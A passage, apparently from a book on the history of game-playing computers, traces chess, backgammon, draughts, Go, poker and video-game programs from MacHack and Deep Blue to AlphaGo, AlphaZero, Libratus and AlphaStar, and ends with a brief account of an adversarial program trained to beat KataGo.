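His description of human players is well supported. The masters De Groot studied considered few positions, and Shannon thought masters recognised familiar patterns that guided their calculations. But it doesn't follow that a machine must work the same way to play well. The argument about danger leaves out an option Shannon had already described, which is to keep a crude definition and look further ahead. A program doesn't need to identify a knight as being in danger if its search reaches the move that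 captures it.

### MacHack

While Dreyfus's criticisms were circulating, Richard Greenblatt at MIT was writing a chess program called MacHack. It entered the Massachusetts Amateur Championship in January 1967, where it drew one game and lost four. According to CASTAC, laboratory staff ran the computer while a colleague at the tournament sent the moves by teletype. A report reprinted by Chess for All Ages (2017) gave MacHack's provisional rating as 1239, in Class D, and described it as "very weak in the endgame". Later that year it became the first program to beat a person in a tournament game.

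Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, arranged for Dreyfus to play it, and Dreyfus lost. The newsletter of a computing society's special interest group on AI printed the game with a single comment, quoted from Dreyfus's paper, "no chess program can play even amateur chess." Dreyfus complained that this misrepresented him, because he had been stating a fact about 1965, not making a prediction.

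He was right about that sentence. It is in the present tense, and the word "Still", which the newsletter left out, makes the meaning plainer. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, an unfinished draft, replied that the sentence served a purpose, since Dreyfus had used the failures of existing programs as evidence that a boundary was near. Papert asked him whether MacHack counted as a significant development. If it did, Papert argued, Dreyfus's method of locating the boundary was unreliable. If it didn't, because the program was not a champion or did not think like a person, Dreyfus had no grounds for calling researchers deluded when they hoped only for ordinary human competence.

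Papert's choice is a fair one to put to anyone who says that a limit is near, though a program rated 1239 was only a modest challenge to Dreyfus. The stronger criticism was that Dreyfus drew conclusions about all digital computers from the small, slow ones of the 1950s, without asking what a machine a thousand or a million times as large could do. Papert also doubted that draughts and chess differ in kind. With 7 as a plausible average number of legal moves in draughts and 30 in chess, six successive moves give about 118,000 lines in draughts and 729 million in chess, a large difference but still one of quantity. Dreyfus had already argued that such a difference of degree becomes a difference of kind in practice. That was reasonable in 1965, but it would remain true only while computers were slow.

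Both sides quoted selectively. Dreyfus had ridiculed the mathematician Norbert Wiener for telling philosophers that chess machines could match textbook moves into the middle game. Papert pointed out that Wiener said in his next sentence that when the machines went wrong they would "go very wrong and commit absurdities". Papert also defended Simon against the charge of hiding failures. The article that Dreyfus accused of making the championship seem close was about people following written rules to find checkmates, and four months later Newell, Shaw and Simon described the existing chess programs as mediocre in a published paper.

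Dreyfus later said that he had never claimed such achievements were impossible. *AI prediction case study 2* rejects this because the 1965 paper strongly suggests a limit, and its sentence about waiting for a different kind of computer is hard to read any other way. Muehlhauser judges the critique largely correct and says that many of its opponents misrepresented it. He takes "digital computer" in the paper to mean a computer programmed with the methods of the time. Dreyfus gave a similar account in *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), where he described his target as the attempt to produce intelligence from facts and rules, and conceded that nobody had proved even this impossible.

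On that reading, he has a strong case about translation and common sense. Rules written by hand did badly in those areas, and systems that learn from examples, which he welcomed in 1992, later did much better. But what he wrote about chess was still wrong, because the programs that kept improving used an evaluation function and a search, the methods he thought would stall.

One of MacHack's opponents had a different complaint. In a 1974 article that Symmetrical Data Security (2023) reprints, he recalls that the program always rushed its pieces out in search of quick action, so a patient player could keep away and watch its position collapse. He found this more boring than playing a person of similar strength, and thought he would still have been wasting his time if the program had won most of its games. He was changing the standard before the program had met it, because he cared about having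 a human opponent and better play could not supply one.

### Levy's bet

In August 1968, at an AI meeting in Edinburgh, David Levy, a Scottish chess champion, beat the computer scientist John McCarthy in a friendly game. McCarthy said that a computer program would beat Levy within ten years. Levy bet that it would not, and McCarthy and Donald Michie, who led AI research at Edinburgh, each staked £250 against him. Seymour Papert and others joined later, bringing the total to £1,250.

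The bet set the programmers a much easier target than Simon's prediction. Levy became an international master, a title far below world champion, so the program had to beat one strong professional rather than the best player alive. The bet also fixed the opponent, the deadline and the format, a match under tournament conditions, which settled in advance most of what people usually argue about afterwards.

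The programs improved faster than Levy had expected. In 1973, David Slate and Larry Atkin at Northwestern University stopped limiting their program to plausible moves and had it examine every move to a fixed depth, Shannon's type A strategy. This had seemed hopeless in 1950 because, without shortcuts, looking one more move ahead for each side takes about a thousand times as much work. Faster computers and a technique for skipping irrelevant replies had since made it practical.

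Levy played their program, Chess 4.7, in Toronto in late August and early September 1978, in a match of up to six games. His plan was to "do nothing but do it well". He avoided sharp positions, where the program's accurate calculation would give it an advantage, and made quiet moves until it weakened its own position, much as MacHack's bored opponent had done. He drew the first game and won the next two. In the fourth he tried a risky, aggressive opening to see whether he could beat the program at its own kind of chess, and lost. He returned to quiet play in the fifth and won, taking the match 3½ to 1½.

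Levy collected his money. He also wrote that Chess 4.7 was far stronger than he had thought possible when he made the bet.

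## Champions beaten at backgammon, draughts and chess, 1979–1997

Ten months after David Levy won his chess match in Toronto, a backgammon program became the first computer program to beat a reigning world champion at a board game. In backgammon, two players throw dice to race their pieces round and off a board, and a lone piece that an opponent lands on has to start again. Before throwing, a player may offer to double the stakes, and the opponent must accept or give up the game.

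Hans Berliner, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and a former world correspondence chess champion, wrote the backgammon program BKG 9.8. On 15 July 1979 it played Luigi Villa in Monte Carlo, the day after he won the world title there. The program won the seven-point match 7–1, for a prize of $5,000.

### What the dice contributed

Berliner had turned from chess to backgammon because searching ahead is of little use there. Two dice can fall in 21 ways and a player can use each throw in about 20 ways, so every turn multiplies the possibilities by about 400, compared with about 35 for a move in chess. BKG 9.8 scored only the positions it could reach with the current throw and chose the one with the highest score.

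The evaluation function in Berliner's backgammon program was a weighted sum, like Claude Shannon's for chess, but its weights changed gradually with the situation. Berliner explained why with a chess example. A king should shelter in a corner while many pieces remain and come out when few do. If a program switches between these rules at a fixed number of pieces, and its position looks better under the first rule, it will avoid the exchange that triggers the switch, even if that loses the game. Changing the weights gradually removes the abrupt switch. The version before this change solved 45% of the problems in a backgammon textbook, and a later one solved 66%.

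Berliner (1980), in *Backgammon Computer Program Beats World Champion*, called Villa "certainly the better player". He analysed the games and found that the program had missed the best move in 8 of the 73 positions where it had a real choice, while Villa had made no serious errors. In the third game the program accepted a double that it should have refused, and won the game only because Villa's dice later forced him to expose a piece.

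The last game was closer still. In *Computer Backgammon* (1980), Berliner reports that the program rolled 31 more steps than Villa over twelve turns each. With fair dice, a lead that large over twelve turns comes up about once in fourteen times. Even so, the program had only about a 20% chance of winning before it threw a double six and took its last four pieces off the board.

A seven-point match is also short. Berliner thought his program was roughly at the level of a good intermediate player, who he estimated would win one against a world-class player about a third of the time. He also suspected that Villa did not take the program seriously at first. A remote-controlled robot represented it in the hall, and the robot had got tangled in the stage curtain at the opening ceremony.

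### TD-Gammon

Gerald Tesauro, a researcher at IBM, built a much stronger backgammon program by letting it learn from games against itself. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, describes how it worked. TD-Gammon's evaluation function was a neural network, a formula with thousands of adjustable weights that turned a position into an estimate of how the game would end. For each throw the program scored every legal move and played the best. It then corrected its weights by this rule:

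change in weights = α (Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) × Σ λᵗ⁻ᵏ ∇Yₖ, summed over k = 1 to t

Yₜ is the estimate at step t, and ∇Yₖ measures how much each weight affected the estimate at step k. The small number α limits the size of each correction, and λ, between 0 and 1, controls how strongly the correction applies to earlier positions. Suppose the program estimates its chances of winning at 50% in one position and 60% in the next. It adjusts the weights so that the first estimate would have been a little higher. With λ at 0.5, the position before these two gets half as much correction, and the one before it gets a quarter. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces the next estimate.

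Arthur Samuel's draughts program had also learned by comparing two of its own estimates, but Samuel chose the features it weighed. Tesauro first gave his network only the positions of the pieces. Its weights started out random, so its early games lasted hundreds or thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in games between people. After 200,000 games it played as well as his previous program, which had learned from the recorded games of experts. He then added that program's hand-made features, and the resulting program played better than any earlier backgammon program.

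| Version | Opponents | Games | Net points | Points per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 1991 | Bill Robertie, Paul Magriel, Malcolm Davis | 51 | −13 | −0.25 |
| 2.0, 1992 | Several leading players | 38 | −7 | −0.18 |
| 2.1, by 1995 | Bill Robertie | 40 | −1 | −0.03 |
| 3.0, 1998 | Malcolm Davis, by then world champion | 100 | −8 | −0.08 |

TD-Gammon lost overall every time, but some of its opponents thought it was at least their equal. Robertie, a former world champion, expected it to be the favourite against anyone in a long session because it never got tired or careless. Davis and Tesauro both analysed the 1998 match and suspected that the program had played better than any human, apart from one very bad doubling decision that probably lost it the match.

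TD-Gammon also changed how experts played. For thirty years nearly all of them had opened with the same bold move after throwing a 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1. TD-Gammon rated a different move higher, and after a few top players tried it with success, the old one almost disappeared from tournaments. Some of the evidence for the program's judgement is circular, because experts checked disputed moves by having TD-Gammon play each position out thousands of times. The tournament results avoid this problem, because people won those games against other people.

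### Chinook and Marion Tinsley

The draughts champion was much harder to beat. Marion Tinsley, an American mathematician, had dominated the game since the 1950s. Jonathan Schaeffer and his team at the University of Alberta started their program, Chinook, in 1989. A year later it finished second to Tinsley in the US championship, which entitled it to challenge him. The American and English federations refused to let a computer play for a human title, so Tinsley resigned the title and signed a contract to play Chinook anyway. Schaeffer recalls that the embarrassed federations hastily created a separate "Man-Machine" championship.

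Tinsley and Chinook met in London in August 1992, and Tinsley won by four games to two with 33 draws. By Schaeffer's count, the two defeats were only Tinsley's sixth and seventh since 1950. One of Tinsley's wins came when Chinook's team resigned a game, which levelled the match at two wins each. Sports Illustrated's *A Checkered Career* (1992) quotes Schaeffer as saying he thought Tinsley, a religious man, saw this as divine intervention.

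The rematch took place in Boston in August 1994. Tinsley withdrew after the first six games were drawn, saying he was unwell, and the title passed to Chinook. Chinook became the first program to win a human world championship in any game. Doctors diagnosed Tinsley with cancer the following week, and he died eight months later. In *World Checkers Champion* (2019), Schaeffer calls the victory "bittersweet".

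Chinook searched at least 19 plies ahead against Tinsley (a ply is one move by one side). Its other strength was a database of endings, which the team built backwards, working out the result of every position with one piece on the board, then every position with two, and so on. Play from each position either reaches one whose result is already known or repeats, which makes a draw. By the time Chinook retired, the database covered all 444 billion positions with eight pieces or fewer. Captures are compulsory in draughts and clear the board quickly, so the program's search often reached the database within ten moves of the start.

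Chinook kept the title against other challengers, and by the time it retired in 1997 it was 200 rating points ahead of the best human, according to Schaeffer. Under the chess rating formula, a 200-point lead gives an expected score of about 76%. This is good evidence that Chinook was stronger than anyone then playing, but Tinsley had died by then, so it doesn't show which of the two was better in 1994.

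### Proving that perfect play is a draw

In *Checkers Is Solved*, Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) proved that draughts ends in a draw if neither side makes a mistake. The game has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions, but they needed to search only about 10¹⁴ of them, working forward from the start until they reached positions in a database of 39 trillion endings.

The proof could leave out so much because showing that draughts is a draw does not require examining every move by both sides. Black moves first and has seven possible moves. To prove that Black can at least draw, the team needed one first move that works against all seven White replies, and they found one. To prove that Black can't force a win, they needed only one adequate White reply to each of Black's other first moves. The same reasoning reduces the work at every later turn.

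The result makes a computer unbeatable from the normal starting position. Tournament players, though, draw their first three moves at random, and the team had not solved all of those openings. The team wrote that solving the game would establish "once and for all" that computers are better than fallible humans. This is true in the sense that a program that follows the proof will never lose, but if it simply accepts draws, it can score less against weak opponents than a human who sets traps. For this reason, Chinook's programmers had made it prefer draws in which the opponent could easily go wrong.

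In these three games, winning a match, holding a title, being the stronger player and being unbeatable were separate achievements, though headlines tend to merge them. BKG 9.8 won a match against a better player. TD-Gammon may have been stronger than opponents who beat it on points. Chinook gained a title because its opponent was ill, and later became stronger than every living player. Its makers could not say that a machine need never lose at draughts until after the proof.

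### Deep Blue's search

Chess programmers spent these years building faster machines. Feng-hsiung Hsu, Murray Campbell and others started work on a chess computer as students at Carnegie Mellon and continued it at IBM. In 1988 their machine, Deep Thought, became the first to beat a grandmaster in a tournament. Garry Kasparov, the world champion, easily beat it in both games of a 1989 exhibition match.

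Its successor, Deep Blue, ran on 30 linked computers, each with 16 specially designed chess chips. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, gives the speed of one chip in the 1997 machine as 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. Together, the 480 chips could in theory have examined about a billion positions a second, but the machine averaged about 200 million, partly because it is hard to divide a search evenly between so many chips.

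With 30 legal moves at each ply, a twelve-ply search covers 30¹², or about 5 × 10¹⁷, lines of play. Checking them all at 200 million a second would take more than 80 years. Skipping replies that cannot affect the choice of move at best halves the exponent, leaving 30⁶, or 729 million, lines, which would take under four seconds. Deep Blue did not reach that ideal, but it had about three minutes for a move, and it followed checks, captures and other forcing lines much further than twelve plies. In a twelve-ply search, one computer handled the first four plies, all 30 computers shared the next four, and the chips completed the last four.

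The chips also evaluated positions. Each recognised about 8,000 features, such as a rook on a column with no pawns in its way, while Shannon's formula had used a handful. The team drew on chess books and the advice of the grandmaster Joel Benjamin, and spent most of the time between the two Kasparov matches improving the evaluation.

### Kasparov's two matches

In February 1996 Deep Blue won the first game of a six-game match in Philadelphia, but Kasparov won three of the remaining games, drew the other two and took the match 4–2. HackerNoon's *Machines that play deep blue* gives Deep Blue's speed then as 50 to 100 million positions a second, at most half its speed a year later.

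The second match took place in New York in May 1997, for $700,000 to the winner and $400,000 to the loser.

| Game | Result | Score, Kasparov–Deep Blue |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 May | Kasparov won | 1–0 |
| 2, 4 May | Deep Blue won | 1–1 |
| 3, 6 May | Draw | 1½–1½ |
| 4, 7 May | Draw | 2–2 |
| 5, 10 May | Draw | 2½–2½ |
| 6, 11 May | Deep Blue won | 2½–3½ |

Near the end of the first game, Deep Blue made a move that seemed to have no purpose. Campbell explained long afterwards that, because of a fault, the program had failed to settle on a move and picked one at random. Distillations' *Thinking Machines* says that Kasparov could not explain the move, and that this helped to unsettle him later in the match.

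The second game caused the dispute. Deep Blue could have gone after pawns with its queen, as Kasparov expected of a computer, but it made quiet moves that left him with no counterplay, and he resigned. Analysts then found that he could probably have forced a draw from the final position by checking repeatedly. Kasparov suggested that a person had intervened, as spectators had suspected with the Turk two centuries earlier, and asked for the printed record of the machine's calculations. IBM withheld it during the match and published it afterwards.

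Spectators were right to suspect the Turk, but there is no good evidence that anyone helped Deep Blue. Later programs running on ordinary computers also found similar quiet moves. In 2017, after going over the games with modern software, Kasparov said that he respected the Deep Blue team more and thought less of both his own play and the machine's.

The sixth game lasted only 19 moves. Kasparov chose a defence he seldom used and allowed Deep Blue to give up a knight for a strong attack. The sacrifice came from the machine's opening book, a library of prepared moves, and not from its search, so people had chosen the most important move of the game before it began. This was not unfair, because human champions also memorise openings that their assistants have prepared.

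Kasparov also objected to the conditions. IBM's team could study hundreds of his published games but refused to show him any of Deep Blue's practice games. This put him at a disadvantage, because champions normally prepare by studying their opponents. He asked for a rematch, but IBM declined and retired the machine, so his complaint could not be tested in a match on equal terms.

Schaeffer had a different reservation. He thought six games were too few to show who is stronger. World championship matches had lasted between 16 and 48 games. If two players are equal and draw half their games, each has about a 39% chance of winning a six-game match. Deep Blue's win is therefore weak evidence that it was the better player, though Schaeffer did not doubt that it was a strong grandmaster. It was beatable, since it lost the first game.

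Objections to the match conditions were fair in 1997, and later matches show how long they stayed important. Vladimir Kramnik, who took Kasparov's title in 2000, could practise against the program Deep Fritz before playing it. He drew 4–4 with it in 2002 and lost 4–2 in 2006, when it examined about 8 million positions a second, a small fraction of Deep Blue's speed.

### "Very fast fruit flies"

Other critics accepted the result but disputed its importance. The Soviet mathematician Alexander Kronrod had called chess the Drosophila of AI in 1965, after the fruit fly on which biologists worked out much of genetics. John McCarthy, who had bet on the machines against Levy, wrote in *Science* in 1997 that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding the flies for racing. There would be some science, he wrote, "but mainly we would have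 very fast fruit flies".

McCarthy also wanted a program to play by methods that would teach people something about intelligence. This requirement predated Deep Blue's win, since Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon had described their chess program in 1958 as a deliberate attempt to simulate human thought. The terms of McCarthy's bet with Levy did not include a method, but betting on an outcome did not commit him to a view of what it would prove.

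The charge that Deep Blue won by brute force is partly right. Schaeffer estimates that Kasparov examined about two positions a second, against Deep Blue's 200 million. But the machine also contained a great deal of chess knowledge. Hsu says that a single chip, slowed to a fifth or a tenth of its normal speed, beat commercial programs 10–0, and he credited the evaluation function. Schaeffer also argues that the success of brute force was one of the main discoveries of research on games. Few people in the 1950s expected that a modest amount of knowledge and a very deep search would be enough to beat a champion.

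The complaint about brute force does not apply to TD-Gammon, which played well with very little search and had learned its judgement from experience. Kit Woolsey, one of the world's best backgammon players, compared it with chess computers in a comment that Tesauro printed in 1995, two years before Deep Blue beat Kasparov. He called the chess computers dumb machines that calculate faster than people, and TD-Gammon "a smart machine which learns from experience".

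### Whether Deep Blue knew it was playing

In a 1999 book review, the philosopher John Searle argued that Kasparov was consciously playing chess, whereas Deep Blue manipulated symbols that meant nothing to it and did not know that it was playing. In his view, the real contest was between Kasparov and a team of engineers.

This revision also adds a quality, but no chess result could establish it, since the same objection would apply to a program that won every game. Searle had made the same kind of argument in 1980 with his Chinese room thought experiment, so he was not changing his standard in response to the match but answering a different question from the one it had settled.

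His point about the engineers is weaker. He credits the makers, as Cicero did with Archimedes' bronze globe. The engineers deserved credit for the machine, but none of them could have beaten Kasparov, even with Benjamin's help. As Shannon had noted, a program can play better than its designer, so the designer's skill cannot fully explain the moves.

### Chess as a poor choice

A third group of critics doubted that chess was a good test of intelligence. They included the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who had come to think that a machine could play chess well without deep thought. The Computer History Museum traces the choice of chess to a narrow view of intelligence among AI's founders, who valued logic and problem-solving over bodily, emotional and social abilities.

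The historian Nathan Ensmenger gives the fullest version of this criticism in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (2011). He argues that researchers did not choose chess only because its rules are exact, since draughts and Go have exact rules too. Chess also had prestige, and many early programmers played it. Its notation had preserved centuries of games in a form that was easy to enter into a computer. It also had a rating system that measured progress and tournaments that programs could enter.

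These advantages favoured minimax search in particular. It was simple to program, tolerated mistakes in the code, and played better on a faster computer without any new ideas. AI researchers had little else that improved so visibly, especially in the 1970s, when governments were cutting their funding. The $100,000 Fredkin Prize, set up in 1980 for the first program to beat a reigning world champion, strengthened the emphasis on winning. Ensmenger concludes that researchers neglected more fruitful approaches, and that computers got much better at chess while "increasingly no one much cared".

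Ensmenger's account explains well why chess crowded out other games and why search crowded out other methods. Schaeffer, who worked in the field, agrees with some of it, and wrote in 2001 that Deep Blue's victory could be seen as freeing researchers from a ball and shackle. It is harder to show that the neglected approaches would have done better. Ensmenger has no comparison with a field that chose differently, and attempts to model human players had generally produced weak programs, which is one reason people gave them up. The search methods also proved useful elsewhere. Schaeffer and colleagues mention planning, optimisation and bioinformatics, where a company used their own work on draughts.

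Losing at chess also doesn't fully explain its demotion. Ensmenger cites researchers who complained in 1989 and 1991 that chess had become a dead end or that minimax had led AI astray. Programs were already beating grandmasters, so these critics could see where the method was heading, but they wrote well before Deep Blue beat the champion.

The programmers could fairly say that they had done what people asked of them. Simon's prediction of a computer world champion named no method, and Shannon had advised against copying people. The Fredkin Prize required a program to beat a reigning world champion, and the IBM team collected it. By those standards Deep Blue succeeded, thirty years after Simon's deadline. It did not meet the aim that Newell, Shaw and Simon had set for their own program in 1958, because it was never meant to think as a person does. Shannon had foreseen that people would have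 to either accept that machines might think or narrow what they meant by thinking, and most of Deep Blue's critics narrowed it.

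## Go, poker and video games, 2015–2026

After Deep Blue's victory, Go was the major board game that computers still played badly. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones never move, but a player captures a connected group by filling the last empty crossing next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A few years before he played against a program himself, Lee Sedol, a South Korean who won 18 world titles, called Go "an incomparably more subtle and intelligent game" than chess, according to *The presentation of self in the age of ChatGPT*.

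### Why chess methods failed

A Go player has about 250 legal moves each turn, compared with about 35 in chess, and a game lasts about 150 moves instead of 80. At Deep Blue's speed, a twelve-ply chess search with ideal pruning takes about nine seconds. The same search in Go would cover 250⁶, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁴, lines of play and take two weeks.

Evaluating positions was just as hard. A chess program can start by counting pieces, but Go stones are all alike. The value of each depends on whether its group will survive, which may not become clear for a hundred moves. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, says that no scientist found rules of thumb that worked.

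Programmers did better with rollouts, in which the program finished the game from a given position many times with fast, nearly random moves and used the proportion of wins as the position's score. From 2006 they combined rollouts with a search that returned most often to the moves that had done well. Programs using this method, called Monte Carlo tree search, reached the level of a strong amateur. In 2014 the best programs still needed a four-stone head start to beat a top professional.

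Shortly after Deep Blue's win in 1997, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that computers might need a hundred years to win at Go. In May 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs, guessed ten years but said he disliked making predictions. A program beat a professional without a head start 17 months later. Coulom knew the existing methods as well as anyone, but the breakthrough depended on adding something to them. Experts have also erred in the other direction. Herbert Simon's forecast for chess, for example, was thirty years too early.

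### How AlphaGo chose a move

AlphaGo, a program by DeepMind, a London company owned by Google, added deep neural networks, which have many layers of adjustable weights, to the methods of earlier Go programs. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how it used them.

DeepMind first trained AlphaGo's policy network, which gives every legal move a probability, on 30 million positions from games between strong players on an internet server. The network learned to predict the human move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier program. DeepMind also trained a simpler version that was right only 24% of the time but ran more than a thousand times faster, for use in rollouts, which are simulated games played to the end.

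Next they improved a copy of the policy network through self-play, in which it played against its own earlier versions. After each game they adjusted its weights ρ by the rule

change in ρ ∝ z × ∂ log p(a|s) / ∂ρ

Here p(a|s) is the probability the network gave to move a in position s, and z is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training makes every move in a won game slightly more likely and every move in a lost game slightly less likely. Good moves in lost games also become less likely, but this evens out over many games. The improved network beat the original in more than 80% of games, and beat a leading Monte Carlo program in 85% without looking ahead.

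A value network then learned to predict the winner from a single position. When the team trained it on complete games, it memorised their outcomes, because successive positions differ by one stone and share the same result. They fixed this by taking one position from each of 30 million self-play games.

During a match, AlphaGo combined the networks in a tree search. At each step down the tree, a simulation chose the move with the highest Q + u. Q is the average result of earlier simulations through that move, and u is a bonus proportional to P / (1 + N), where P is the policy network's probability for the move and N is the number of visits so far. In an example with invented numbers and a bonus of exactly P / (1 + N), move A has a probability of 0.40 and move B has 0.06, so the search tries A first. If three visits to A give an average result of −0.05, A's total is −0.05 + 0.40/4 = 0.05.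 B's total is still 0.06, so the next simulation tries B.

When a simulation reached a new position, AlphaGo scored it by averaging the value network's prediction with the result of one rollout. After thousands of simulations, it played the move it had visited most. The network trained to imitate people worked better in this search than the stronger network trained by self-play, presumably because people consider a wider range of promising moves. AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue, which partly answers the complaint about brute force.

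### Fan Hui, Lee Sedol and Ke Jie

| Opponent | Standing | Match | Result for AlphaGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan Hui | European champion | October 2015 | 5–0 |
| Lee Sedol | Winner of 18 world titles | March 2016 | 4–1 |
| Ke Jie | World number one | May 2017 | 3–0 |

Fan also won two of five informal games played at a faster pace. The 2016 paper said that AlphaGo played at the level of the strongest humans, but the match had not shown this, because Fan ranked far below them. Lee expected to beat AlphaGo 5–0 or 4–1.

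AlphaGo won the first three games in Seoul. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, which convention advised against so early in the game, and some commentators thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo had estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play that move, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*. The move turned out to be strong, and *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* uses it as its example of knowledge that only a machine had.

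Ada Lovelace denied that the Analytical Engine could originate anything. AlphaGo's move 37 is a better counterexample than any of Deep Blue's moves, because nobody had suggested it to the program, whereas people had put Deep Blue's decisive knight sacrifice in its opening book. One can still object that move 37 followed from the training AlphaGo's makers devised, but a human champion's training also explains much of how the champion plays.

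Lee won the fourth game with move 78, an equally unexpected play that wedged a stone between two of AlphaGo's. The program answered badly. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's head, said that AlphaGo's estimate of its winning chances was about 70% after the mistake and collapsed only eight moves later. Professionals later found that a correct reply would have defeated Lee's move.

A player facing an equal opponent would win at least four of five games about 19% of the time, so the Seoul match alone was modest evidence that the program was stronger. Much stronger evidence came around the New Year of 2017, when a new version called Master won sixty quick games online against leading professionals. Ke wrote then that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". (*How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* places the remark after his 3–0 defeat, but he made it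 four months earlier.) Ke lost that match even with three hours of thinking time per game, so the speed of the online games did not explain Master's success.

### What AlphaZero removed

AlphaGo had learned from human games, which left room to say that it was recombining human knowledge. DeepMind then took the human contributions out.

| | AlphaGo | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human games | Yes | No | No |
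| Hand-made features of the position | Yes | No | No |
| Rollouts | Yes | No | No |
| Networks | Policy and value | One combined | One combined |
| Use of the board's symmetry | Yes | Yes | No |
| Games | Go | Go | Go, chess, shogi |

AlphaGo Zero started with random moves and trained only by playing against itself. Silver and Hassabis (2017) report in *AlphaGo Zero* that after three days it won 100–0 against the version that had defeated Lee. After forty days it beat Master 89–11.

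Silver, Hubert and colleagues, in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, extended the method to other games in 2018. AlphaZero's network gives move probabilities p and an expected result v, and training reduces the quantity

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises a wrong prediction of the result z. The second pulls p towards π, the proportion of visits that the search gave to each move. If the network gives a move a probability of 10% and the search spends 60% of its visits there, training raises the 10%. The last term keeps the weights θ small. The search chooses better moves than the network does alone, and training teaches the network to predict those moves without searching.

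In chess, AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games against Stockfish, a leading conventional program, lost 6 and drew the rest. It examined 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million. When DeepMind first announced a victory over Stockfish, in December 2017, chess programmers objected that Stockfish had played with a fixed minute per move, little memory and no opening book. For the 2018 matches DeepMind gave Stockfish championship hardware and three hours per game and, in an extra match, a strong opening book. These changes addressed the critics' main objections, and AlphaZero still won clearly. The two programs ran on different kinds of chip, so nobody can say exactly how equal the contest was.

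AlphaZero also weakened the argument, seemingly supported by Deep Blue's 8,000 chess features, that strong play needs human knowledge of the game. However, it needed separate training for each game, and the version that played chess could not play Go.

### Libratus and Pluribus

Charles Babbage argued that a machine can play any game of skill, but he assumed that both players see the whole position. Poker players can't see each other's cards, and a player who always bets high on good cards and low on bad ones soon reveals how good their cards are.

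Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University wrote Libratus for the two-player form of no-limit Texas hold'em, in which a player may bet any amount. Its basic strategy came from a method called counterfactual regret minimisation. The program plays a simplified version of the game against itself, and after each decision it works out how much more each alternative would have won. It adds up these "regrets" and chooses actions in proportion to the positive totals. If the totals are −20 for folding, 30 for calling and 10 for raising, it never folds, calls 75% of the time and raises 25%. Averaged over training, its play approaches an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. In a two-player game, an equilibrium strategy does not lose to any opponent in the long run.

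The full game has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, so the simplified version grouped similar hands and bets together. As it played, Libratus worked out a finer strategy for the rest of the hand. Overnight, it added responses to bet sizes its opponents had used. It bluffed without being programmed to, because betting on some weak hands is part of the equilibrium strategy.

In January 2017 Carnegie Mellon's poker program Libratus played 120,000 hands in a Pittsburgh casino against four leading professionals, who shared $200,000 according to their results. To reduce the effect of luck, the organisers dealt the same cards at two tables with the sides reversed. Libratus finished $1,766,250 ahead in chips, or about $14.70 a hand, in a game where the compulsory opening bet was $100. An earlier program from the same university had lost a similar match in 2015.

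Pluribus, which Brown and Sandholm presented in 2019, played against five people at once. In six-player poker, an equilibrium strategy doesn't guarantee that a player will avoid losing on average, so the case for Pluribus rested entirely on results. Over 10,000 hands against a pool of 13 professionals, it won 4.8 big blinds per hundred hands after a statistical correction for luck. The standard error was 2.5, so the plausible range runs from about zero to nearly ten. In a separate experiment, five independent copies of Pluribus also beat two professionals, who played one at a time. The evidence is good but weaker than the evidence for Libratus.

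### Reaction speed in Dota 2 and StarCraft II

Video games added a difficulty that board games lack, because players act continuously and can win by being quick. In Dota 2, two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. OpenAI trained a program called OpenAI Five on the equivalent of 45,000 years of self-play, and in April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. The public could then challenge it for a few days, and it lost 42 of 7,257 competitive games.

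OpenAI Five played a reduced version of Dota 2, with 17 of the 117 characters available and some abilities banned. It received the state of the game as a list of numbers, so it had the exact health and position of every visible character at once, while a person has to look around the screen. OpenAI had slowed its reactions from 80 milliseconds to about 200, which is roughly human speed.

DeepMind's AlphaStar caused a sharper dispute over StarCraft II, in which players build an army and fight with it at the same time. In December 2018 it beat two professionals, Dario Wünsch and Grzegorz Komincz, 5–0 each. DeepMind pointed out that AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions a minute, fewer than either opponent. Critics replied that it made bursts of more than 1,000 precise actions a minute during battles, and that professionals' high counts include many redundant clicks. AlphaStar also saw all the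 visible parts of the map at once, and it played only one of the game's three races on a single map. Komincz beat a version that had to move the camera as people do.

The objection to AlphaStar's speed was fair because DeepMind had credited its wins to strategy, and an army that dodges perfectly can win with a poor strategy. ENIAC's speed drew no such objection because speed was what the Army wanted. DeepMind accepted much of the criticism. In 2019 it limited AlphaStar to 22 actions in any five seconds, made it use the camera, and entered it anonymously on the game's public server with all three races. AlphaStar finished above 99.8% of ranked players, which is "exceptional" but not "superhuman" on the scale that Morris and colleagues proposed. This is a smaller claim than the 10–0 result had suggested, but it is much better supported.

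### A weak player that beats KataGo

KataGo, a free program that David Wu published in 2019, learned Go much as AlphaGo Zero did and plays far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat it. The attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo, learned only from its own moves, and used KataGo's network to predict the replies. Its training took about 14% as much computing as KataGo's.

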